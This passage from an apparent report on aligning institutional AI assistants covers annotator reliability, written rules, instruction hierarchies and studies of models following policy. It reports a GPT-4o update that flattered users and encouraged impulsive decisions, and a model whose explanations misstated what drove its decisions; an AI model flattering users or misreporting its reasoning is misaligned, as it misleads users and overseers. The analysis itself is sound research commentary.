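Filtering can also remove people who hold unusual but real views, depending on the test. A repeat test compares an annotator only with herself, so the adviser would pass if she chose the long reply every time, even if nobody else on the panel ever did. If the university instead removed people who often disagreed with the majority, it would remove her first.

The objection is stronger against the variance measure, because an annotator can score worse on it for making distinctions. Suppose the adviser wants long replies about withdrawals that could affect a student's visa and short replies about other withdrawals. Her ratings on withdrawals would vary a great deal, for a good reason.

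The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with the pairs in which they expected one prompt to seem more harmful. One researcher chose which prompt that would be, and an unexpected answer might reflect values the researchers don't understand. For instance, they expected a question about household items used for self-injury to seem less harmful if the writer added that she wanted to avoid the risks. About 11% of annotators rated that version more than 15 points *more* harmful. Some may have been careless, but others may have suspected that the stated purpose was a pretext.

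Discarding every unstable answer would also be a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chooses a reply in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, and they leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They advise reviewing flagged annotators and items before excluding anything. With a panel of three, an institution can do this by asking the flagged annotator why she answered as she did. They couldn't predict inconsistency from age, politics or other traits, so an institution can't avoid the problem by hiring a certain kind of person.

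### When the annotators are language models

An institution could get much higher agreement by using language models as annotators. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, judged the same 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. Any two students agreed 77% to 80% of the time, any two models 90% to 96%, and a student and a model 74% to 90%.

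Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. Their best evidence is that two of the three students agreed with every model more often than with either other student, so the models' labels didn't follow a standard foreign to people. But all three students worked on computer science, and the third agreed with the models only 74% to 80% of the time.

The models' agreement with one another is weaker evidence because it measures consistency, not accuracy. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors agree on only 68% of two-way choices, while two who are each right 60% of the time but make the same errors agree on all of them. Language models learn from overlapping text, so they probably share many errors and tastes.

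The procedure may have raised the models' agreement too. Each model scored both answers for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, did so again with the order swapped, and averaged the results with equal weights. The students chose one answer or called a tie. Models scoring on those four criteria might all prefer the university's long reply because it is more complete and conciseness isn't one of the criteria.

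Tamber and colleagues report how agreement can rise faster than accuracy. They had four newer models judge whether messages leaked private information, with and without access to human annotations of other messages for the same situation. The annotations raised the models' average kappa with one another from 0.47 to 0.71. In a separate test, showing the models the annotations for the other message in a pair raised their average kappa with the researchers' own labels only from 0.45 to 0.54. The two tests used different messages, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But giving all the models the same annotations would probably make their judgments more alike even where the annotations are wrong, and sharing a supervisor would probably have the same effect on human annotators.

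### What a small panel should report

A small panel should report how often each member gives the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If people contradict themselves this often, low agreement between colleagues may have little to do with different standards.

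In other tasks, annotators are consistent with themselves but still differ from one another. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.33 between annotators for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form.

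To tell these situations apart, a panel needs both repeated pairs and pairs that several members judge. On any given pair, let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the probabilities that annotators $a$ and $b$ choose the short reply. Let $S_a$ and $S_b$ be how often each repeats her own choice, and $C_{ab}$ how often the two agree. If every judgement is independent, then on average

$$\frac{S_a+S_b}{2}-C_{ab}=\mathbb{E}\big[(q_a-q_b)^2\big].$$

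If the registrar and the adviser each repeat their own choices 85% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time, the difference is 0.20. Their probabilities of choosing a given response then typically differ by about 45 percentage points, so they have different standards. If they repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, the difference is 0.03 and most of the disagreement is noise. Annotators who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably using a separate session. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For the university's annotators, this would mean 50 to 80 repeats each, or up to about two hours and 40 minutes of extra work.

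The report should give the number of repeated and shared pairs, both raw agreement and kappa, and how often annotators used each label. It should break these figures down by type of question, because near-perfect agreement about deadlines could hide disagreement about how to answer a student in distress.

It should also give the reasons for disagreements. Each annotator should write down their reasons before discussing the pair with the others. The registrar and the adviser may disagree because one misread a date, because they understand the policy differently, or because they have different ideas of what students want. Only students can settle the last kind of disagreement.

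## Would written rules work better than labels?

The invented university could write down what it expects instead of using comparisons. For the question about week nine, the registrar might write that the assistant should give the deadline and the petition form, say what share of late petitions succeeded last year and on which grounds, and not predict whether an individual petition will succeed. This would take her ten minutes. The university would have to supply the figures, but the rule would make the assistant include them, which her labels could not do.

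A student who wonders why the assistant won't estimate her chances can read this rule, and the students' union can campaign against it. The university can change the rule by editing a sentence, whereas changing a preference learned from labels requires collecting new labels and retraining the model. A rule can also state an exception directly, such as "keep replies short unless the student seems distressed", which the model might not learn from the panel's few labels on such messages.

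OpenAI gives similar reasons for publishing its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended, and anyone who changes a rule has to do so explicitly. OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make the text unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which of two conflicting values should take priority. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all the difficult choices and people would have nothing specific to debate.

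But rules leave gaps. Suppose a student asks in week nine on behalf of a roommate who is in hospital. The registrar's rule doesn't cover requests for someone else, so the model has to work out what the registrar would have wanted. OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law for situations its drafters did not foresee, and adds worked examples of difficult cases. Applying a principle takes discretion, and with written rules the model exercises much of the discretion that annotators would otherwise have had.

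Rules also miss what staff know but can't put into words. The adviser may sense that a reply will frighten a first-year student without being able to say which phrase is at fault, but she can still reject that reply in a comparison. The university could recover some of this knowledge by drawing rubrics from conversation logs, but a rubric is also a written summary of something staff do partly by feel.

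Written rules also don't ensure that more people have a say. The same three administrators could write them, and the registrar's preference for short answers could become a rule: "no more than 80 words". Dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, but they work for one company. The advantage of written rules is that outsiders can see the 80-word limit and object to it, whereas they would have trouble finding the same preference in the labels.

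### Provider, institution, user

A university that rents a model adds its rules to those of the company that made the model. That company trains the model to put the company's rules first, the university's system prompt second and the user's requests third. OpenAI calls this order the chain of command. It calls an institution that builds on its models a "developer" and reserves "system message" for its own instructions, so the university's system prompt has developer authority.

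The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year has five levels:

| Level | Who writes the instructions | What the university can change |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI; mostly prohibitions, such as on helping with serious violence | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI; for example, rules that vary with the user's age | Nothing |
| Developer | The university, with some defaults from OpenAI | It writes its own rules and can override the defaults |
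| User | The student, with defaults from OpenAI such as truthfulness and objectivity | It can overrule the student, and can override the defaults explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI; defaults such as tone and style | It can override them, even by implication |

The university can therefore set the tone, length and format of replies and restrict the subjects the assistant discusses. The student can adjust whatever the university leaves open, and the root rules still protect her. For instance, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A university's prompt is not supposed to be able to override this section.

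Her other protections are weaker than those of someone who uses ChatGPT at home. OpenAI promises that customisation in its own consumer products will never override a principle above the guideline level, but it only encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to do the same. A university could therefore tell its assistant to present the summer courses in a favourable light without breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

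OpenAI justifies this latitude partly on the grounds that developers who restrict users too much will do worse in an open market. It also points out that users can turn to its consumer products instead. Neither argument helps the student much, because her university has no competitor for questions about its own deadlines, and ChatGPT can't give her an official answer about the university's petitions committee.

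OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. The version of 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The order of authority remains the same. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the bounds set by both (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

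OpenAI has removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the style of a reply should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. A university that wants every student to receive replies in the same style now has more reason to say so in its own prompt. According to Infobae, developers and users may still ask for a particular point of view, but they must do so explicitly, because the model should not base its point of view on a guess about what they would like to hear.

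Anthropic also distinguishes three parties whose instructions its model Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on Claude, and the users. Anthropic can issue supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and it wants Claude to prioritize these over general helpfulness. A hospital that built its assistant on Claude would therefore take on medical guidance that none of its doctors wrote. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes precedence over those guidelines and describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. It consists largely of values rather than detailed rules. Lawfare notes that these values inform Claude's response without dictating it exactly, so even Anthropic leaves much to the model's judgement.

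### The provider's annotators are still there

When the university writes "be concise", the model applies the meaning of "concise" that it learned in training. Part of that training usually consists of preference labels from the provider's own annotators. Written principles have replaced some of these labels. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's model uses its constitution to criticise and revise its own answers during training, instead of relying solely on human feedback. The university can't inspect the human feedback that remains. It can set a length in words in its prompt, but it can't define every word the prompt contains.

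The meaning of the university's prompt can also shift when the provider updates the model. In February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, in ChatGPT and for developers, to make its tone more measured. In May it changed GPT-5.5 Instant so that fewer replies were overly long or full of bullet points. An assistant running on an updated model could have changed its manner even though the university's prompt stayed the same. If the university trained and hosted an open model itself, it would at least decide when to change versions.

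### Do models follow the values they are given?

OpenAI acknowledges that its own models do not fully follow the Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company repeated this in October 2026. Training can lag behind the text or teach something inconsistent with it, and training can't cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then go wrong in a new setting. An institution that can only prompt a model should probably expect less control than a company that can retrain it.

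Research on standing instructions to language models is contradictory. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 that make claims about such instructions. In some studies, stating values explicitly reduced unsafe answers, or ranking them explicitly resolved conflicts between them. In others, models remained unsafe for their purpose despite explicit safety instructions. The review cites several of the same papers for both findings, so a single study can have mixed results.

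Three studies in the review suggest that models follow established values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user defines. This is a problem for institutions, which write prompts to add what the provider left out. The university's rule about giving the accepted grounds for a petition should be easy to follow because it makes the model more helpful. Its rule against predicting the outcome may be harder to follow, because when a student begs for an estimate, giving one would be helpful in the ordinary sense.

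Neumann and colleagues also found reports that models resolve conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy, and sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction more reliably than the higher one. Models can lose track of rules in long conversations. Their answers become less stable when the prompt contains more guidelines, when the guidelines conflict, or when their order changes. Because rules are easy to add, a university may respond to every complaint with another one and gradually make its assistant less predictable.

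The review doesn't show how often a current model would break the university's rules, because it collects and sorts claims instead of pooling measurements, and its search ended in 2025. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better with the Spec on its own tests, though it acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. Those tests also cover rules that OpenAI wrote and trained its models to follow, so they don't show how well a model follows a rule that a registrar added last week.

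Neumann and colleagues warn that a well-worded prompt may give readers a "false sense of control", and they find this risk in government policy. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to federal agencies disclose the system prompt as evidence of ideological neutrality, and the guidance that followed doesn't clearly require anyone to test what the prompt does. Universities can make the same mistake. The University of California, San Francisco's page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* describes the Model Spec as defining "the rules that govern all GPT models", while OpenAI describes it as a target that its models do not yet meet. The page links to the December 2025 version, which OpenAI has replaced at least twice.

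Neumann and colleagues propose testing behaviour against clear thresholds before release, recording every version of the prompt, and testing the layers of instructions together. For the rule about predictions, the university could write 50 versions of the week-nine question, including long conversations in which the student pleads, and count how often the assistant breaks the rule. It would need to repeat the test whenever it edits the prompt or the provider updates the model.

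### How an institution and a model weigh the same facts

One can check in a single reply whether the assistant gave the deadline. It takes many cases to find out whether a model applies a policy in which a number of facts count for different amounts. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, did this for a court and a bank. They adapted a method that psychologists have long used to study the judgements of experts such as doctors:

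1. Describe every case by the same list of facts, which they call cues.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the institution's past decisions from the cues. The fitted weights estimate how much each cue counted.
3. Give a model the same descriptions, ask it to decide, and fit the same regression to its decisions.
4. Compare the two lists of weights.

For the comparison they use cosine similarity. If $w_{\text{inst}}$ and $w_{\text{model}}$ are the lists of weights, it is

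$$\cos\theta=\frac{w_{\text{inst}}\cdot w_{\text{model}}}{\lVert w_{\text{inst}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each cue and adds up the products. The denominator divides this sum by the lengths of the two weight vectors, so only the proportions between weights matter. The result is 1 for identical proportions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

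Suppose the university's petitions committee gives medical evidence a weight of 2 and good grades a weight of 1. A model with weights of 4 and 2 scores 1. A model with weights of 1 and −2 scores 0, since it gives some credit for medical evidence but counts good grades against the student. A model with weights of 1 and 2 scores 0.8 even though it reverses the committee's priorities, so that score may make the model seem closer to the institution's policy than it is.

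Weller and Barkett took 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights under Article 6, the right to a fair trial. Half of the decisions had found a violation. They described each case with 45 yes-or-no cues on matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases, first without guidance and then with written instructions that set out the court's policy by listing which cues had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in its past decisions.

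| Model | Similarity without guidance | Change with the policy written out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | +0.045, not significant |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | No significant gain |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | +0.045, not significant |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.750 | No significant gain |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.710 | No significant gain |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | +0.176 |
| Mistral Large | 0.083 | No significant gain |
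| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.062 | No significant gain |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | +0.682 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | +0.906 |

Two models from the same company had the highest and lowest scores, and neither price nor general benchmark results predicted the ranking. An institution that picks a model for its price is therefore also picking a set of weights without knowing what they are. Models whose weights were more similar to the court's also reached its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between similarity and accuracy across the ten models and all the conditions.

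Written guidance can make a large difference, since GPT-5.4-nano went from −0.211 to about 0.70. But Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 also started close to zero and did not gain significantly, so Weller and Barkett overstate the result when they write that the guidance "reliably closes the gap" for misaligned models. In a third condition, they showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 0.755, while Grok 4.1 Fast, which had been among the best, dropped by 0.346.

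The "court's policy" in this study is a set of weights that Weller and Barkett estimated from past decisions, not something the court wrote. The result shows that some models can follow a rough list of priorities, but not that they can follow case law or a university's regulations. The estimate is also incomplete. Given one case with a violation and one without, the regression ranks them correctly only about 71% of the time. The researchers don't describe holding out any decisions to test the models on.

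GPT-5.4-mini ranked as the most similar to the court, but it had also read the cases and coded the 45 cues, possibly in a way that suited its own later decisions. Repeating the comparison with cues coded by lawyers would show whether its lead is real.

### When the record contains discrimination

The bank's data gave a very different result. The German Credit Dataset, from the 1990s, classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks and records 20 facts about each. Weller and Barkett ran five of the ten models on it and analysed a sample of 300 good and 300 bad risks.

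| Model | Similarity without guidance | With the bank's policy | Accuracy without guidance | Applicants classed as good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 0.117 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 0.207 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 0.076 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | −0.056 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

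Writing out the policy moved every model's decisions slightly closer to the bank's, but none came close to matching them. Random guessing would have been right half the time, and a regression on the bank's own decisions was right 71.5% of the time. Even models with nearly equal accuracy made very different decisions. DeepSeek-v3.2 would have rejected almost everyone, while GPT-5.4-mini would have accepted about two applicants in three. When the researchers told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved too few applicants, it approved 99.5% of them.

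Weller and Barkett suggest that the court's policy was easier to follow because it rests on stable, published doctrine, whereas the bank's policy combined real signs of risk with social judgements that anti-discrimination law has since partly superseded. This may be right, but two institutions are too few to establish it. The models may also simply be bad at this task, as the researchers acknowledge, and results no better than chance can't show much about why institutions succeed or fail in steering models.

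The more useful finding is that the bank's policy gave weight to marital status, sex and being a foreign worker. A cue that combines marital status and sex had a weight of 0.16, and being a foreign worker had 0.13, compared with 0.17 for length of employment and 0.16 for housing. These figures show how much each attribute counted but not which applicants it harmed. A model that copied the bank perfectly would have reproduced these weights and received full marks on a test of how well it matched the record.

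The models did not copy this part. When they received the bank's policy, their average weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their average weight on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. Their weight on marital status and sex stayed about the same, moving from 0.08 to 0.07. Four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status, with Claude Haiku 4.5's weight falling from 0.15 to 0.03.

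Weller and Barkett interpret this as resistance to the discriminatory part of the policy, perhaps because of the models' safety training. The evidence is only suggestive, because each figure is a share of a model's overall weighting. When the weight on some cues rises, the shares of others fall, so part of the fall may not reflect resistance. Even if the models do resist, an institution can't rely on it, because providers may later change which instructions they train models to refuse.

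A model's own account of its decisions isn't conclusive either. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although that status had fairly little effect on its decisions. An auditor who read only the explanations would have thought the model more discriminatory than it was, and could make the opposite mistake with another model.

### Past practice, stated policy and the law

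When an institution says it wants an assistant to decide or answer "as we do", it may mean any of three things, which differ in the credit case. *Past practice* is what its staff have done, and *stated policy* is what its published rules commit it to. *The law* limits both. Weller and Barkett's method estimates past practice but can't show whether that practice was legitimate.

Imagine that the petitions committee has tended to approve petitions that include a specialist's letter, and that students from abroad rarely have one. The regulations mention only "serious illness", and the law may require the university to treat other evidence fairly. An assistant trained on old decisions would learn to ask for the letter. An assistant trained on the registrar's labels might learn the same thing, because she has seen which petitions succeed. If she wrote the rules from memory, she would turn the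 same habit into an official instruction.

When the law, stated policy and past practice conflict, the law has to come first, and policy should normally prevail over practice until the university changes the policy. Past practice is still worth studying, because staff may have good reasons for it that aren't in the regulations. Before writing any rules, the university could estimate how much weight each factor carried in decisions on old petitions and ask the committee to explain any surprising results. This could also reveal problems that predate the assistant, such as nationality having carried weight.

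A few hundred petitions would give noisy estimates, and the regression can't account for anything nobody recorded, such as a phone call from a parent. The method works on decisions with a yes-or-no outcome, which a reply about a deadline doesn't have. For those replies, the university could instead compare how often replies to similar students mention the petition, or how strongly they encourage it.

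### Letting the community write the rules

It is easier for a whole community to help write rules than to label replies, because people can propose a rule or vote on one without first judging hundreds of replies. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2024. About 1,000 Americans suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. Buyl and colleagues borrowed their 21 principles from this project.

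The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model might refuse. This shows that a company can train a working model on rules from outsiders, but the researchers still chose whom to invite, edited the statements and decided how much support a statement needed.

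OpenAI has used public input more loosely. In pilot studies, it had around 1,000 people review its models' behaviour and propose rules. OpenAI says the early results led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Its September 2025 changes to the Spec also drew on a public process called Collective Alignment. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treats the public's views as evidence, because it remains free to ignore them.

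A university could go further than either company if its senate agreed in advance to adopt any lawful rule that won enough support. It would need to publish the proposals it rejected or reworded, since whoever edits the proposals has much of the power over the result.

Voting works best for rules that most people support, such as a rule that replies should give the accepted grounds for a petition. If the campus is split over how much sympathy a reply should contain, a process that requires broad support will produce no rule on sympathy. The provider's training would then determine the amount by default, unless the university let each student choose.

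## How can an institution get better labels from limited effort?

Written rules can't capture everything the adviser senses in a draft, so the university will still want some labels. Its budget is 3,000 labels, about 100 hours of work. Further labels from the same three administrators add little, so collecting all 3,000 from them would be a waste. The university could choose other judges, find out what the labels reward before training on them, or measure what students do after reading a reply.

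### Keep the annotator's name with the label

The easiest change is to add a column to the data recording who gave each label and in what role. The university can then give the adviser's judgements more weight later without asking anyone to label again.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a classifier around this idea. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Annotators disagreed about whether a comment was toxic at all 35.9% of the time, and standard training settles such disputes in favour of the largest group. Jury learning makes the choice explicit:

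1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, using her own past ratings and those of people with a similar background.
2. The person in charge describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The description can also reserve seats for whichever group a comment is about.
3. The system draws many juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's rating.
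4. It averages the ratings within each jury, returns the median of these averages, and shows how much the juries differed.

Eighteen moderators of online communities then chose their own juries. These included 2.9 times as many non-white people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people as the dataset would by default. This changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. So it matters who sits on the jury, but the study can't show that the moderators chose the right people, and the members of their communities had no say in the choice.

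Jury learning needs far more annotators than the university has. Gordon and colleagues had 17,280, with about 31 ratings each. A model trained on three administrators' clicks can't predict what students would choose, so the extra column would let the university reweight the views it has but not add missing ones. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model that predicts ratings at least as well as jury learning and trains about twice as fast, but it still needs many annotators. Its advantage was clearest on a safety dataset whose diverse annotators often disagreed.

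*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury that chooses among an assistant's written answers, whereas jury learning sorts comments. The method learns a few scoring functions, $V$, from a large dataset. All annotators share these functions, but each annotator $n$ has her own short list of weights, $w_n$, so her reward model is $R_n=w_nV$. The assistant drafts several answers, the jurors' reward models rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Adding a juror requires only a new list of weights, for which ten comparisons can be enough, according to earlier work that Freedman cites.

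The voting rule can change the outcome. Suppose five of nine jurors want a short reply and four want a long one, and the model has drafted one long reply and three nearly identical short ones. If each juror votes only for her favourite, the short replies might get two, two and one votes, and the long reply wins with four. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to the jurors' next choices. Under that rule, a short reply would win by five to four.

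A university could perhaps learn the scoring functions from a public dataset and then ask 100 students for ten comparisons each. But functions learned from general conversations may not measure whether a reply gives the accepted grounds for a petition. Every answer would also require several drafts and a vote. Freedman tested the pipeline only on simulated annotators with values typical of different centuries.

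### Rubrics from conversation logs

Once an assistant is running, users' replies also indicate what they think of it. *Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) uses these replies from logs of Microsoft's Copilot and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o reads each reply and infers whether the user was satisfied and what they wanted. For example, a user who answers a debugging tip with "I already checked that" probably wanted something more specific.

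GPT-4o then compares what two groups wanted from the same kind of task and keeps the differences it rates as important. The result is a *rubric*, a list of qualities in plain words. For novice programmers, the list might include basic explanations and step-by-step guidance. If the groups don't differ, the rubric is empty and both groups get the same treatment.

The developer can put the rubric in the prompt or train a separate model for each group. For training, a model writes a counterpart to each logged answer, using the other group's rubric when users liked the original. The developer then trains on these pairs with DPO. The table shows how often the results beat the unmodified Llama 3 8B model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

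| Group and task | Rubric in the prompt | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, programming | 65.8% won, 25.0% lost | 71.3% won, 25.9% lost |
| Experts, programming | 57.1% won, 42.0% lost | 53.2% won, 40.6% lost |
| Users in the US, creative writing | 45.5% won, 53.5% lost | 55.0% won, 26.5% lost |
| Users in China, creative writing | 58.5% won, 23.9% lost | 55.2% won, 20.8% lost |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that training works better with plenty of data and prompting works better with little. They count experts among the groups with little data, but when they compared the two methods directly for experts, the trained model beat the prompted one 53% to 38%. The results for China, where they had only 800 conversations, fit the conclusion better. The trained model lost 55% to 28% to a model that had made up its own criteria for Chinese users.

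GPT-4o did almost all the judging in this study. It inferred users' satisfaction, classified programmers as experts or novices, wrote the rubrics, and then simulated the user choosing between answers. Ten people checked a small sample and agreed with it about 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the group. The rubrics do seem to reflect real differences between the groups, because the method found fewer differences for most tasks when the expert and novice labels were shuffled at random.

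This approach would take none of the university's annotators' time. Mondal and colleagues found that results levelled off at about 1,000 conversations. But someone would have to obtain students' consent, choose the groups and check the rubrics for stereotypes. If a rubric for international students asked for simple English, the university could show the rubric to some of those students and ask whether they agree.

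### Read the labels before training on them

Suppose the three administrators have already finished their 3,000 labels. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out what such labels reward without guessing in advance, whereas BA-DPO can correct only a bias that the developer has named. The paper distinguishes *measurable* preferences, the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ, from *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict which answer people choose.

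Their method, WIMHF, first converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated data with a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model looks at five strong examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard a description if it fails to predict where the feature appears in other pairs. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the choice:

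$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the first answer relative to the second, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. The coefficient $\beta_j$ shows how much feature $j$ matters when the two answers are equally long. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.

Across seven public datasets, these few features achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. In a dataset where annotators explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

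The datasets often reflected opposite preferences. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's hh-rlhf, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in hh-rlhf. An institution that adds a large public dataset to its own few labels could therefore import a standard that its annotators would reject.

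Movva and colleagues also tried to repair the LMArena data. They found the pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the 1,000 clearest cases. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the right answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained on the swapped labels reached 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The swap produced a large gain for little work, but the new model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers tested a reward model rather than a finished assistant.

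Swapping labels also replaces the annotators' judgement with the developer's. Few people would object to this when the request is for something dangerous. But if the administrators turned out to penalise replies that mention the ombudsman, swapping those labels would be a policy decision, and the university should treat it as one.

A feature's description doesn't explain why people chose as they did. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant. The university's annotators might likewise reject replies about deadlines that mention counselling,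 which could teach the assistant to omit it when a student needs it.

WIMHF can't show whether annotators rewarded wrong answers. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning probably don't capture whether the answer is true. The university's dataset is also small for this method. With four of 32 features active in each pair, an average feature would appear in about 375 of the 3,000 pairs, which is enough to detect a ten-point preference but not a three-point one.

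The first two steps don't require any labels, however, so the university could run them on its drafts before anyone starts judging. If these turned up only differences in length and greeting, the university would know to write more varied drafts before spending 100 hours judging them.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues described in 2025, has a similar aim but prompts a language model to compress the labels into written principles. Movva and colleagues report that WIMHF found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including LMArena's preference against refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. Inverse Constitutional AI also doesn't show which preferences the drafts allowed annotators to express. WIMHF's developers made this comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Written principles may still be more practical for a small institution,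 because a committee can adopt or reject them like any other rule.

### Ask the users to vote

The university could also occasionally show students two replies and ask which they prefer, as ChatGPT does. The votes would take little effort to collect and would come from people with real questions, but some students would click at random to move on. The usual checks wouldn't catch this, because the university can't choose the students' questions or ask a student to judge the same pair again.

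Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to detect careless voters by taking the two replies from models of unequal quality. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability $\mu$. A user with attentiveness $\eta$, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full attention, then chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\mu=0.74$ and 50 votes, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times, and a user who votes at random picks it about 25 times, give or take three or four. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, $\eta$, from these counts, and the developer drops the users with the lowest estimates. If the two models are equally good, the method can't distinguish attentive users from random voters.

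In four tests with DPO, dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the original model by one to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. But Cai and Li simulated all 400 users. They used a reward model to make the attentive users' choices and made the others at random, so the careless users behaved exactly as the method assumes. Few students would cast 50 votes about deadlines and fees. The filter would also remove a student who sincerely preferred the weaker model's short replies, because she would look inattentive.

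Even perfect filtering can't stop attentive users from rewarding the wrong thing, which is a more serious problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

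Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

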